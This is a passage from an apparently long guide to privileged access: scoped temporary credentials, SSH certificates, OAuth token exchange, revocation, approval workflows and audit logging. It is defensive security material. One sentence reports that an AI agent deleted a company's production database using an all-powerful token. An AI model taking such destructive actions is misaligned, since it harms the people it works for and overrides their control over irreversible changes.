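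Many credentials are *bearer tokens*, strings of characters that work for whoever has them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is a standard for OAuth, which lets a program reach a service with a token instead of the owner's password. It defines a bearer token as one whose user doesn't have to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

Since a copied token works as well as the original, they recommend a lifetime of one hour or less, a limited scope, and a stated *audience*, meaning the services that should accept the token. Without a stated audience, a stolen token meant for a minor service might also work at an important one. They also advise against putting tokens in web addresses, which browsers and servers save in histories and logs.

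AWS credentials are slightly safer in transit, because the engineer's tools sign each request with a secret key and never send the key. Signing doesn't help if a thief copies the file that contains the key. Barrett and colleagues describe a further check at Google, where access depends on both the user's credentials and her device's credentials.

### Temporary cloud credentials and the session policy

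AWS can issue credentials that expire. In the example firm, a broker requests them once somebody has approved a grant:

1. The broker calls an AWS operation named AssumeRole. It names a role, a duration and, optionally, a *session policy*, which limits this one set of credentials.
2. AWS checks that the broker may take on the role.
3. AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a security token, according to AWS's *API Operations*.
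4. The broker passes all three to the engineer, whose tools use them for her requests.
5. AWS checks each request against the role's policy and the session policy.
6. When the time runs out, AWS refuses the credentials, and she needs a new set.

The credentials last one hour by default, and a firm can raise the maximum to 12 hours.

AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that the credentials carry the intersection of the two policies, which is what both allow. Suppose a role allows its holder to read, write and delete on all 25 databases, which makes 3 × 25 = 75 combinations of action and database. The session policy allows her to read and restart `orders`. The result is

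{read, write, delete} on 25 databases ∩ {read, restart} on `orders` = {read} on `orders`.

| Request | Role | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read `orders` | Allows it | Allows it | Allowed |
| Restart `orders` | Doesn't allow it | Allows it | Refused |
| Write to `orders` | Allows it | Doesn't allow it | Refused |
| Delete `orders` | Allows it | Doesn't allow it | Refused |
| Read any of the other 24 | Allows it | Doesn't allow it | Refused |

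The credential allows one of the role's 75 combinations. The restart is refused because a session policy can't add permissions to a role, and this role never included restarting. The refusal may surprise the engineer, because her request mentioned the restart and the approver agreed to it. The broker should compare each request with the role before it asks for approval, or she will discover the problem in the middle of a repair.

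A session policy could also have prevented the mistake in the `orders` repair, where the engineer deleted the restored copy instead of the damaged original. If her credentials had let her delete only the original, AWS would have rejected the request to delete the copy.

Only the broker should be able to call AssumeRole for this role. The session policy is optional, so an engineer who could assume the role herself could omit the policy and get all 75 combinations.

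AWS also ignores the caller's own permissions once it has issued the credentials. A broker with almost no permissions of its own can therefore hand out a powerful role. An engineer using the temporary credentials has to switch back to her own for any of her 48 permanently allowed actions that the role doesn't include.

AWS limits the text of session policies to 2,048 characters. If a database's full name takes about 50 characters, a policy has room for roughly 40 names, which is enough for this firm but not for one with hundreds of databases. Storage buckets need another check because they can have their own policies. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS normally adds the permissions in a resource's policy to those of the identity when both are in the same account. A firm that reads only the role and the session policy could therefore misjudge what a credential can do to a bucket.

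### SSH certificates

Engineers usually log in to servers over SSH using a pair of keys. The private key stays on the engineer's laptop. Traditionally, the firm copies her public key to every server, where it works until somebody deletes it. With 40 engineers and 100 servers, the firm has 4,000 entries to keep up to date.

An SSH certificate replaces those entries with a signed statement that a certain public key may log in to certain accounts until a certain time. HashiCorp's *Signed SSH certificates* explains how to issue them with Vault, the company's program for storing and issuing credentials:

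1. Vault creates a signing key, and the firm installs the public half on every server.
2. An administrator defines a role, which sets the terms of the certificates. In HashiCorp's sample they last 30 minutes.
3. The engineer signs in to Vault through the company's identity provider and sends her public key.
4. Vault signs it and returns a certificate.
5. She connects to the server with the certificate and her private key.
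6. The server checks that the signing key it trusts produced the certificate, and lets her in.

Unlike a bearer token, a certificate can't be used by a thief who doesn't also have its private key, but the certificate and key are usually on the same laptop.

*SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft standard by an OpenSSH developer, describes a certificate that can list account names, set start and end times, and restrict the engineer to one command or to certain network addresses. A server that doesn't recognise a restriction of this kind must reject the certificate. Barrett and colleagues' single-command login needs a separate key for each task, but with certificates the firm can choose the command each time it issues one.

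The format also permits a certificate with no end date, so expiry depends on how the firm configures the issuer. HashiCorp's sample role lets users request a certificate for any account name, and an older edition of HashiCorp's *SSH Secrets Engine (API)* warns that this includes the server's administrator account. A firm that copied the sample would issue certificates that expire quickly but aren't narrow.

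### Database accounts created on demand

An engineer who logs in to a database directly gets no IAM check on what she does there, so a session policy can't limit her. The firm can have the broker create a database account for each grant:

1. The broker keeps an administrator account on the database.
2. After approval, it creates a new account with a random password and an expiry time, and gives it only the permissions in the grant.
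3. It passes the name and password to the engineer.
4. When the grant ends, it removes the permissions, closes any open connections and deletes the account.

These accounts can be narrower than a cloud role. PostgreSQL, for example, can restrict an account to one table or to some of its columns. An engineer correcting delivery addresses then couldn't read payment details or accidentally empty the table.

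The expiry time alone isn't enough to end access, because in PostgreSQL it applies to the password, which stops new logins but leaves open connections working. PostgreSQL also won't delete an account that still owns a table, so deletion can fail if the engineer created one during the repair. The broker should report failed deletions, or old accounts will accumulate.

### Workload identity federation

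Programs need credentials too, and firms often store a long-lived cloud key in a pipeline's settings. *Workload identity federation* removes the stored key by having the cloud provider trust another system's statement about which program is running. For a deployment from GitHub to AWS, it works like this:

1. The deployment job asks GitHub for a signed token that names the project and the branch.
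2. The job sends the token to AWS through an operation called AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity.
3. AWS checks GitHub's signature and compares the token with the conditions that the firm attached to the role.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials for the role.

AWS explains that the caller in this operation has no AWS identity and therefore no permissions of its own. Only the conditions on the role determine who can assume it, so they must name the firm's project and branch. If they required only GitHub's signature, a stranger's project could also assume the role.

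Federation alone wouldn't have stopped the attack on the European Commission, because malicious code inside a job can use any credentials the job obtains until they expire. The attacker attached a new access key to an existing user. That takes a single command, and role credentials can call almost any AWS service if the role allows it, so an hour would have been long enough. A short lifetime protects the firm only if the role can't create longer-lived credentials.

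### OAuth scopes and token exchange

Outside the cloud provider's own system, services often accept OAuth tokens whose scopes are short labels such as "email" or "profile". One service often has to call another for the same person, and passing on her original token would give the second service everything that token allows. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a way to swap it for a narrower one. Suppose an engineer at the example firm uses a support tool that needs a customer's record:

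1. Her request reaches the tool with her token.
2. The tool sends the token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, along with its own name and secret and the address of the records service.
3. The authorization server checks the tool's secret and her token, then applies its policy for the records service.
4. It returns a new token for that service. In the standard's main example, the token lasts 60 seconds.
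5. The tool calls the records service with the new token.

A single request can name several scopes and several services, and the resulting token carries every scope at every service. If a tool needs to read billing data and edit customer records, and it asks for "read" and "write" at both services, it gets four rights, including the right to edit billing data. Two separate requests would produce two tokens with one right each.

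The new token can identify both the tool and the engineer, which Jones and colleagues call delegation, or only the engineer, which they call impersonation. With impersonation, the records service can't distinguish the tool from the engineer, so its log would show the tool's mistakes as hers. Delegation is the better choice for a firm that wants to investigate errors.

A delegation token can list a chain of programs, but the service must base its decision only on the person and the latest program, and treat the earlier ones as information. If a firm doesn't want an untrusted program to start such a chain, the authorization server has to refuse to issue the token. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's draft proposal, argues that existing standards don't represent these relationships consistently, although AI agents and other programs increasingly act for people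 across organisations.

### The revocation gap

Suppose the firm issues a 60-minute token and withdraws the grant ten minutes later because the approver realises the engineer asked for the wrong database. The token works for another 50 minutes unless the resource checks the grant again. If withdrawals come at random moments during the token's life, the token keeps working for an average of 30 minutes after withdrawal.

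Longer sessions make this much worse. AWS gives the example of an employee who takes on a role at 8 am with a 12-hour session. An administrator removes him from the company's sign-in system at 9 am, but he keeps his AWS access until 8 pm.

The gap depends on what the resource checks and when:

| Credential | What the resource checks | How to withdraw it early |
|---|---|---|
| AWS temporary credentials | Current permissions, at every request | Add a rule that denies the holder |
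| SSH certificate | Signature, dates and account name, at login | Block the key on each server and end open sessions |
| On-demand database account | Password at login, permissions at every statement | Remove the account's permissions |
| OAuth token that contains its own permissions | Signature, dates, audience and scope, at every request | Usually, wait for it to expire |
| OAuth token that refers to a record at the issuer | The issuer's record, at every request | Change the record |

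The simplest remedy is a shorter lifetime. With five-minute tokens the gap can't exceed five minutes, but a two-hour grant then takes 24 tokens instead of two. The firm also depends more on the issuer. If the issuer fails for ten minutes, everyone with a five-minute token loses access, possibly while repairing an outage. With 60-minute tokens that expire at evenly spread times, only about one holder in six would be affected. The minimum lifetime for AWS temporary credentials is 15 minutes, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

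The resource can instead ask the issuer about the token on each request, as it does for the tokens in the table's last row. Jones and Hardt note that this may take an extra exchange between them. If that takes 20 milliseconds, a script that makes 500 requests in sequence runs ten seconds longer, which hardly matters for a repair but might for a busy website. Availability is the larger problem. If the issuer is down 0.1% of the time, or about 44 minutes a month, the resource must either refuse everyone during those minutes or accept tokens that it can't check. Remembering each answer for a minute would remove most of the delay, and a revoked token would keep working for at most that minute.

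AWS already evaluates permissions at every request. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke the credentials themselves but that changing their permissions has the same effect. The change may take a few minutes to apply everywhere.

Revoking a role's sessions can also cut off the wrong people. The "Revoke active sessions" button denies access to everyone who assumed the role before the button was clicked or within about 30 seconds afterward, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. If three engineers are using the database repair role and the firm uses the button to stop one of them, the other two also lose access until they get new credentials.

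To block one person, the firm can write a rule against her *source identity*, a label that AWS attaches to a session and keeps when the holder switches roles. The firm must set up the label beforehand. Otherwise, AWS warns, someone who has switched to a second role under a different session name could escape the block. AWS's *Revoke user access* also requires advance preparation for people who sign in through IAM Identity Center, the AWS service that TEAM uses.

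All these ways of withdrawing access depend on someone knowing there is a reason to, as when an employee leaves or an approver changes his mind. A short lifetime protects better than fast revocation against a theft that nobody has noticed. In the European Commission's case, the first alerts came five days after the theft, and any one-hour credential would have expired days earlier.

A short lifetime doesn't stop a thief who can renew the token. The sample response in Jones and Hardt's standard contains a one-hour access token and a *refresh token*, which a program can trade for new access tokens. The firm has to protect the refresh token as carefully as a password. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange typically won't return a refresh token.

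Token exchange can prolong access after revocation, because revoking the original token doesn't normally revoke the tokens that a program obtained with it. How much this matters depends on the lifetime the issuer sets for the new tokens, which is one minute or one hour in the standard's examples.

Credentials can also outlast a grant that ends on schedule. If the broker issues a 60-minute credential at minute 110 of a two-hour grant, it works until minute 170. The broker should shorten the last credential to fit, but with AWS's 15-minute minimum, even the shortest one would work until minute 125.

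### All-powerful tokens, forgotten files and coarse scopes

Some services offer only one kind of token, which can do everything its owner can and never expires. An AI agent used a token with full permissions to delete the production database of PocketOS, a software company. A firm that uses such a service can't narrow the token, but it can keep it in a secure proxy that lets engineers perform only the operations they need. It can also open a separate account with the service for each system, so that each token gives access to less. If neither is possible, the firm has good reason to choose another supplier for production data.

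Credentials also end up in files. AWS's command-line tool keeps temporary credentials in a folder on the engineer's computer until they expire. That does little harm if they last an hour, but an old permanent key in a forgotten script still works years later. AWS notes that blocking an engineer's role sessions doesn't affect permanent keys that belong to a separate user account. The firm therefore has to find and delete those keys as well.

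A firm that sets up a safer system such as Vault and supplies its own SSH signing key may have to save that key in a file without a password while uploading it. HashiCorp tells administrators to destroy the file immediately afterwards. Letting Vault generate the key avoids the problem.

Scopes are often too coarse to limit a token to one resource. Each authorization server defines its own scopes, and one such as "databases:write" would cover all 25 of the example firm's databases. The firm could define a scope for each action on each database, but three actions on 25 databases would take 75 scopes. A token exchange can specify the service where the token should work, but usually not the record or database within it.

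The service itself therefore has to check whether the person may access the item she requests. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents, programs that act for people, which may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request. It argues for authorizing each action instead of granting broad trust at the start. Such checks are more precise than any scope, but every service has to implement them.

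### Trusting the issuer

Every mechanism here moves power from the engineers to the systems that issue their credentials. Anyone who steals an SSH signing key can sign a certificate that never expires for any account on any server that trusts the key. Anyone who takes over the database broker gets its administrator accounts. Jones and colleagues warn that an authorization server lets a thief trade one stolen token for others if it doesn't check which program is making the request.

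The issuer holds its powers all month, like the pipeline's deployment role. If one broker at the example firm could assume all three eligible roles, it could change permissions at any time, so the firm should put the role for changing permissions behind a separate broker that few people can modify.

AWS also enforces limits that a compromised broker can't override. It applies the role's own policy regardless of the session policy the broker sends, and it refuses a session longer than the role's maximum. A broker limited to the database role could never grant access to the servers, but it could request new database credentials every hour until somebody noticed.

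## Deciding requests: justifications, approvers and automatic rules

A broker can't judge whether a request makes sense. If someone approves a request to delete the wrong database, the broker issues a credential that allows it. So the firm also has to decide what engineers must include in a request for access, and who or what approves or denies it.

### What a justification is for

A *justification* is the stated reason attached to a request. Writing one can make the requester reconsider, and it gives the approver facts for the decision. It also leaves a record for later review and deters people who would have to lie in writing.

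The first and last of these effects don't depend on anyone reading the justification. Having to enter a reason might have stopped the developer in Amazon's load balancer outage. The effect probably fades for someone who pastes in the same reason every day.

Approvers and investigators need the content of a justification. GitLab staff request access to the live service through Teleport, and the company's published *Teleport Approver Workflow* requires the reason to include a permanent link, usually to an issue (a page in GitLab's task tracker). The issue must explain why the engineer needs access now and what she will use it for. The approver then judges whether the requested role fits.

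GitLab's *Update file Connect_to_Rails_Console_via_Teleport.md* quotes two refusals that show how strictly an approver can apply the rule about links. An engineer wanted read-only access to debug a database query that was timing out, and linked to a Slack conversation. The approver refused because Slack messages disappear after 90 days. The engineer tried again with a link to the relevant line of code, and the approver asked for an issue or a customer support ticket instead.

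The first request described the problem and pointed to the discussion, and that was probably enough to decide on. The refusals protected the record, which is reasonable for a company that may have to explain a year later why somebody looked at its live data. But the engineer could have met the rule by opening an issue himself, and the link would then have proved only that he had opened one.

### Tickets that software can check

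Barrett and colleagues recommend *structured justification*, a reference such as a bug, ticket or customer case number that software can look up. When a support worker at Google views a customer's payment details, she can attach the number of the case she is working on, and software can confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened it. They say this check would be much harder to automate with free text.

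How much a ticket reference proves depends on how the software uses it. Suppose the example firm has 50,000 customers, and a support worker cites ticket 12345 in a request to see a customer's record.

| What the software checks | Records she can open with the ticket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50,000 |
| The entry looks like a ticket number | 50,000 |
| The ticket is open and is hers | 50,000, until she closes it |
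| The ticket comes from the customer whose record she wants | 1 |

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management belongs in the first row. It lets a firm require a ticket number, but Microsoft describes the field as information-only and says the service doesn't check it against any ticketing system, so an invented number works as well as a real one. Barrett and colleagues suggest moving down the table in stages, first limiting access to workers who have an open ticket, and later limiting those workers to particular customers and data, for a limited time and with the customer's approval.

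The last check would also have caught the mistake of the engineer who meant to delete `orders-old` but typed `orders`. Her ticket would have named `orders-old`, so software that compared it with her command could have refused the deletion. Most justifications don't prevent this kind of slip, because the engineer believes what she writes. The comparison works if the name in the ticket came from somewhere other than the command, but it would have missed the mistake if she had pasted the wrong name into both.

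Requiring a ticket doesn't suit all work. An engineer who looks into an odd graph before any customer has complained has no ticket unless she opens one, and a thief using her account could open one too. For its riskiest access, the firm could accept only tickets opened by another person or a monitoring system. Barrett and colleagues warn that the checking software takes extra work to build and may change how on-call and customer service staff do their jobs.

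### Who should decide

A firm can let requesters approve their own requests as long as they leave a reason, or it can require approval under an automatic rule or from a teammate, the resource's owner, or two people.

| Who decides | What the decision adds | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The requester, with a logged reason | A pause and a record | Low risk, such as reading settings |
| An automatic rule | A check against facts in other systems | Low or medium risk, and urgent repairs with a narrow scope |
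| A teammate | A second look from someone who knows the work | Medium risk, such as changes that a backup can undo |
| The resource's owner | Knowledge of who depends on the resource | High risk, such as deleting a database |
| Two people | Protection if one approver is careless or a thief controls one account | Highest risk, such as changing permissions |

Self-approval does little to stop someone who has stolen an account, because they can type a reason as easily as its owner. For this reason, Tenable's *5.3.4 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Global Administrator role activation* requires another person's approval for Microsoft's most powerful directory role. Chico State's *Privileged Identity Management (PIM) Governance Requirements* goes further, requiring staff approval for all the university's administrator roles except two it considers low-risk, for billing and service support.

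GitLab sorts requests by environment and by whether the engineer can change anything. Read access to a test system needs no approval. A people manager in engineering or security can approve read access to production, but only site reliability or database engineers can approve changes to it. As an exception, managers responsible for the customer portal may approve changes there if each change affects a single customer.

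This division makes sense because a manager knows whether someone's work requires looking at production but may not know whether a command is safe. For read-only access, whether the person needs it matters more than whether a command is safe.

Microsoft doesn't require approvers to hold any role. A firm can therefore add approvers without adding administrators, but it may end up with approvers who don't understand what they are approving.

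### When an approver adds information

An approver improves a decision by knowing or noticing something the requester missed. A colleague may know that the finance team still runs a quarterly report from `orders-old`, or that the engineer named on a 03:00 request is on holiday. Otherwise the approval adds only delay and some deterrence. Barrett and colleagues count deterrence as a benefit, since an insider risks disciplinary action and an outside attacker must compromise a second person or get a harmful change past one.

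An approver can catch more mistakes when the request includes the exact command. Suppose the engineer with the wrong name in her clipboard asks for the database repair role for two hours, to clean up after a migration. Nothing in the request is wrong, so a careful approver agrees. If she has to submit the command itself, the approver sees that it will delete `orders`, skip the final snapshot and delete the automated backups, any of which might prompt a question.

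For this reason Barrett and colleagues prefer approving one specific action to approving membership in a powerful group. For most access to Google's production machines, another person reviews each command before a safe proxy runs it. Microsoft's *Get started with privileged access management* describes a smaller version for its email service, where a firm can attach an approval policy to a single task instead of a whole role.

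An approver can still misread an exact command, particularly when the names are as similar as those of GitLab's two database servers. The approval screen should add facts that the requester didn't type. If it showed that `orders` had answered 40,000 queries in the past hour, the approver could tell that `orders` was in use without noticing a missing suffix.

Approving every command is slow. If an engineer runs 30 commands to find a fault and waits a minute for each approval, she loses half an hour and occupies a colleague throughout. If the colleague approves a role instead, she waits only once. Barrett and colleagues accept broad approval for unusual repairs that no tool covers. For an emergency rollback, they suggest other limits, such as letting the administrator connect only to the relevant machines, from a computer without internet access.

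### Approvers who can't refuse

An engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing at her desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team after the fact, or having somebody independent review a share of all approvals. They advise firms not to build an approval system until they are sure people can say no, because the system would otherwise have little value. The example firm could also have software choose among the qualified approvers, so that a requester can't pick a colleague who never asks questions.

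A second person's approval also gives less protection if everyone works on the same kind of laptop, since an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. Google therefore shows a risky operation on the requester's phone, which the company locks down more tightly than a laptop, and waits for her to confirm it there. Phone confirmation doesn't stop a dishonest employee, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

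A firm can also require more than one approver. Teleport's *Dual Authorization* describes how to do this for a powerful role, and AWS's service for reaching individual servers can require several levels of approvers. AWS collects these approvals one level at a time, so the waits add up.

### Waiting for an answer

Few organisations publish how long their approvals take, and hardly any publish how many requests they reject. The best available figures on approval times come from Avner (2026), who writes in *Announcing Approval Escalation*, a post for the access management vendor Apono, that manual approvals take 430 minutes on average and that half of all approvals take about a minute. He credits "industry data" without naming a source.

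If both numbers are right, the slower half takes (430 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.5 = 859 minutes on average, or more than 14 hours. Avner blames the long waits on approvers who are on holiday, in meetings, asleep in another time zone or overwhelmed by notifications. The quick approvals aren't necessarily a good sign either, because although some requests are simple enough to judge in a minute, an approver can also click the button that quickly without reading the request.

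Okta's *Wealthsimple cuts app access wait time from 48-plus hours to one hour* (2024) reports that the customer cut its average wait from 48 hours to one. The requests were for internal software, so the figure is weak evidence of how long an engineer would wait for access in the middle of a repair.

In *Improved process needed for production TSH sessions during EMEA hours*, a GitLab engineer describes a day when seven requests for production sessions were deleted or expired during European working hours, while a direct message to the on-call engineer had gone unanswered for over an hour. This is one person's account of a bad day, with no count of the requests that went through.

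Under GitLab's approver instructions, a request now goes to any available engineering manager if the requester's own manager is away. Avner's product reassigns requests automatically. In his example, a request moves to a backup approver after 30 minutes and to another after a further hour, so the third person might first see it 90 minutes after the engineer asked. That delay is fine for maintenance planned for next week but too long when customers can't place orders. In Microsoft's service, an unanswered request expires after 24 hours, and customers can't change this limit.

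The example firm could keep a second engineer on call at night to approve requests, which would double its on-call hours from 730 to 1,460 a month. But an approver who has just woken up knows little about the fault and will probably agree to whatever the on-call engineer proposes. An automatic rule that checks for an open incident may then be based on better information than her approval.

### Automatic rules

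An automatic rule can approve a request based on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. Badman and Kosinski consider such rules unavoidable for a service account that makes thousands of requests a day, and an AI agent may soon make as many.

AWS's *Create approval policies for your nodes* describes the fixed order in which AWS's service for reaching servers applies its rules. The service first checks a deny policy that covers the whole organisation, then an automatic approval policy, then policies that require human approval. The deny policy blocks only automatic approval, so the request can still go to a person. Automatically approved access lasts one hour, which customers can't change, while access approved by a person can last up to two weeks. AWS suggests automatic approval for servers that store nothing, such as those that only display web pages, and human approval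 for database servers.

Rules can also conflict. If a firm has one human-approval policy for servers labeled "Production" and another for servers labeled "Database", every request for a server with both labels fails, and the engineer has to find someone who can edit the policies. A firm should test for such conflicts before an outage exposes them.

The usual rule for urgent work is to approve engineers who are on call. A sample policy in AWS's *JITNA Cedar policy examples* lets anyone reach development servers and lets members of an on-call group reach production servers. It checks only group membership, so an engineer whose shift has ended still qualifies until someone removes her from the group.

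Teleport can check the on-call schedule in PagerDuty, a service that alerts on-call engineers and tracks incidents. Teleport's *Run the PagerDuty Access Request Plugin* describes the feature as approving requests from engineers who are on call for a service affected by an incident. Its example configuration is looser and approves any request from the on-call team for a named service, whether or not that service has an incident.

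Suppose a thief has the on-call engineer's credentials, and the example firm has six incidents a month, each lasting three hours. A rule that requires only an on-call shift would approve his requests at any hour of the month. A rule that also requires an open incident would approve them during 18 of the 730 hours, or 2.5% of the time.

That protection disappears if he can open an incident himself. The firm should accept only incidents that its monitoring or another person opened, and send all other requests to a human approver. It also has to protect the programs that supply the rule's data. The PagerDuty key in Teleport's instructions can create and modify incidents, so anyone who steals it could create the incident that a stricter rule requires. Barrett and colleagues note more generally that poor data leads to incorrect access decisions, and advise firms to review the systems that produce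 it.

A free-text reason is no use to an automatic rule, because anyone who knows the rule can type the words it checks for. Teleport's conditions can test the wording of a reason, and its documentation gives the example of a reason equal to "resolve an incident".

### A hypothetical 10,000 requests

As an invented example, suppose a larger firm receives 10,000 requests a year, about 40 each working day. Fifty of them would cause harm, because either the engineer made a mistake or a thief sent the request. The approvers reject half of the harmful requests and 2% of the other 9,950.

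| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 25 | 199 | 224 |
| Approved | 25 | 9,751 | 9,776 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 25 of the 224 rejections (11%) are correct. The approvers decide 9,776 requests correctly (25 rejections and 9,751 approvals), or 97.8%, whereas approving everything would be correct 99.5% of the time. But they halve the number of harmful requests that succeed. At two minutes a request, reviewing takes 333 hours a year, or about 13 hours for each harmful request stopped. That is a small amount of work to prevent the loss of the live database, but a large amount to prevent an unnecessary restart.

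Experience will make approvers more likely to say yes, because only one request in 200 is harmful and eight of every nine they refuse are harmless.

A rule that rejected suspicious requests, with the same error rates, would turn away 199 people with good reasons, some of them during an outage and with no one to appeal to. Doubtful requests should therefore go to a person, as they do under AWS's deny policy. Automatic refusal is appropriate when the facts leave almost no room for error, such as when the ticket belongs to a different customer.

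Automatic approval helps if the rule can pick out requests that are unlikely to do harm. Suppose a rule approves 8,000 of the 10,000, including ten of the harmful ones. The approvers now review 2,000 requests, of which 40 are harmful. If they reject at the same rates as before, they stop 20 harmful requests and wrongly refuse 39 people, so about a third of their rejections are correct. But 30 harmful requests now succeed instead of 25. To keep that number at 25, the approvers would have to catch 25 of the 40, or 62.5%. They might manage it with a fifth of the workload, but the firm would have to check.

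A rule that approved 8,000 requests at random would let 40 harmful ones through, and the approvers would stop five of the other ten, so 45 would succeed. The value of automatic approval depends on how well the rule separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a thief who knows the rule will send requests that satisfy it. The firm should assume that the ten harmful requests could become 30, and should exclude from the rule any action whose damage it couldn't repair, such as deleting a database.

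Requiring a second approver for every request would reduce the harmful approvals to 12 or 13, if the two decided independently and either could refuse. It would also roughly double wrong refusals, to 394. Assuming independence is optimistic, since an approver who sees that a colleague has already approved a request may check it less carefully.

The calculation also leaves out repeat requests, which most people would make, as the GitLab engineer did. A thief with an even chance on each attempt would succeed within three attempts 87.5% of the time, so a refusal should also alert the engineer named on the request, through a channel other than the account that sent it.

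The example firm has only 24 manual interventions a month, or 288 a year. At the hypothetical rates, that means one or two harmful requests and about six wrong refusals a year. Reviewing 24 requests at two minutes each takes 48 minutes a month, so the firm needs automatic rules to cover the night rather than to save its approvers' time.

| Eligible role | During the day | At night |
|---|---|---|
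| Repairing databases | A database engineer approves | A rule approves the on-call engineer for one hour if monitoring has opened an incident on that database, without the right to delete |
| Servers and networks | A teammate approves | The same rule, for the affected servers |
| Changing permissions | Two people approve | Two people approve, even if someone has to wake them |

The broker can withhold the right to delete by attaching a session policy to the credentials. If `orders` fails at 03:00, the on-call engineer can restore a copy and switch the application to it without waking anyone. She can delete the damaged original in the morning, after a colleague checks the name.

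## Logging, reviewing and measuring access

An approver knows what an engineer plans to do, but the firm can find out what she did only if it keeps a record and somebody reads it.

### What a useful record contains

Suppose the engineer who restored `orders` from a backup also deleted the damaged original, and a colleague investigates a month later. These are two records he might find:

| Question | Poor record | Useful record |
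|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | `admin`, a shared account | The engineer's own name and the database repair role |
| Under which grant? | Nothing | Grant 212, 14:00 to 16:00, with the approver's name |
| For what reason? | "Maintenance" | The incident that monitoring opened at 13:41 |
| What did she do? | Opened a session at 14:02 | Deleted `orders` at 15:20, keeping a final snapshot |
| What was the result? | Nothing | AWS accepted the request, and the deletion finished at 15:26 |

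*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists what a record should establish: what type of event happened, when and where, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which applies to organisations that handle payment card data, has a similar list. Neither list includes the grant or the reason, so a firm that logged only the listed details could prove that the engineer deleted `orders`, but not that anybody had agreed to it.

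The details of an operator's access usually sit in different systems. AWS records an action such as a deletion, while the access system records the grant that allowed it. The broker can link the two records by putting the grant's number in the AWS session name. Neither system records the statements an operator types inside a database, so the firm also has to turn on the database's own log.

The systems' clocks must agree, as PCI DSS requires. If the database server's clock runs ten minutes slow, a deletion made at 16:05, after the grant ended, will appear to have happened at 15:55, when the grant was still active.

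A log can also contain too much. NIST warns that logging what people type may reveal personal information, so the example firm's tool for correcting customer records should log the customer's number and the field that changed, but not the new address.

The people whose actions a log records shouldn't be able to edit it. The PCI Security Standards Council requires firms to prevent individuals from modifying logs, copy logs promptly to a central server or another medium that is hard to alter, and record whenever anyone stops or pauses logging. NIST says that people who administer access should not also administer auditing. At the example firm, the three people who can edit entitlements should have no control over the logs.

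### Logs of commands and recordings of sessions

When an engineer restarts a replica with a tool that can only restart replicas, one log line can describe the whole event: who restarted which replica, when, and whether it came back. An investigator can also conclude that she didn't read customer data through that tool, but still has to check whether she had any other access at the time. Barrett and colleagues value detailed logs because they support strong claims about what a user did and did not do.

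If an operator opens a terminal session and runs a script called `fix.sh`, a recording shows the script's name and output. It may not show what the script changed, and the operator could edit or delete the script before anyone reviews the recording. Barrett and colleagues add that SSH can carry several sessions over one connection, which makes the records harder to separate.

Google keeps complete transcripts when engineers get emergency command-line access. It also feeds the commands into software that looks for malicious behavior, but acknowledges that this detection is reactive and that people can evade it. Transcripts still have some value when no tool limited to the task exists.

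The log of a narrow command must include its inputs. An engineer who deletes `orders` instead of `orders-old` uses the same command, so a log of command names alone would not show the mistake. NIST describes analyzing the full text of powerful commands on a separate system from the one where people run them.

### Teammates look for bad practice, a central team for breaches

Barrett and colleagues describe two kinds of review at Google. In the first, teammates check whether people followed good practice, for example by spending part of a weekly meeting on the emergency access that engineers used during the last on-call shift. Teammates know what the work requires, so they can notice when a colleague keeps using emergency access to reach something he probably doesn't need. Having to explain each use also encourages people to improve the ordinary tools.

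A central team looks for security breaches. If an attacker takes over a database engineer's account and uses it to get into the network team's systems, each team might see one or two odd actions and dismiss them, while a central team can see the actions on both teams' systems. It can also set alerts that few people know about, for example on a decoy database that nobody has a reason to open. Barrett and colleagues advise involving the legal and personnel departments in such monitoring.

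Reviewers inside and outside the operator's team both have weaknesses. A teammate may be a friend of the person under review, and an outside auditor may want to be hired again. A central team often can't tell whether a restart at 03:00 was sensible, although a ticket number that software can check gives it some of the missing context.

A weekly meeting is also too infrequent to stop an attacker. In the European Commission breach, the attacker attached a new access key to an existing user on the first day, and the first alerts came five days later. The PCI Security Standards Council requires firms to log all changes to credentials and to use automated tools to review security events and the logs of critical systems at least once a day. A daily check for new keys might have exposed the attacker on the second day.

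The example firm has five or six grants a week, so its engineers can review every one. With 40 engineers, it probably has no central security team, but it can send automated alerts to someone who can't request the roles.

### Reviewing grants to make them unnecessary

Google reviews grants of production access to find out which tools are missing, and the example firm can do the same. When its engineers review the 24 grants from one month, they find that nine were for restarting a database replica that had fallen behind. The firm's restart tool covers servers and failed jobs but not databases, so each restart required a two-hour grant of the database repair role. That role also allows engineers to delete databases, so the nine grants gave them that right for a total of 18 hours when they only needed to restart replicas.

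The firm builds a tool that restarts one named replica. The tool does not restart primary databases, and it restarts a second replica only after the first has caught up. That leaves 15 grants a month, and the engineers' privilege-hours fall from 48 to 30.

At the assumed 0.1% risk for each manual intervention, the chance of a major outage in a year falls from about 25% to 1 − 0.999^180, or about 16%. If each change made through a pipeline or tool carries a fifth of that risk, the total chance falls from about 40% to 35%. The improvement is modest because the restarts still happen and the tool can fail too.

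A replica that needs restarting nine times a month probably has a fault, and engineers will be less inclined to look for it once a tool lets them restart the replica in ten seconds. The firm should count the restarts and make somebody responsible for finding the cause. The other 15 grants were all for different jobs, so another tool would save little.

### How periodic access reviews become routine approval

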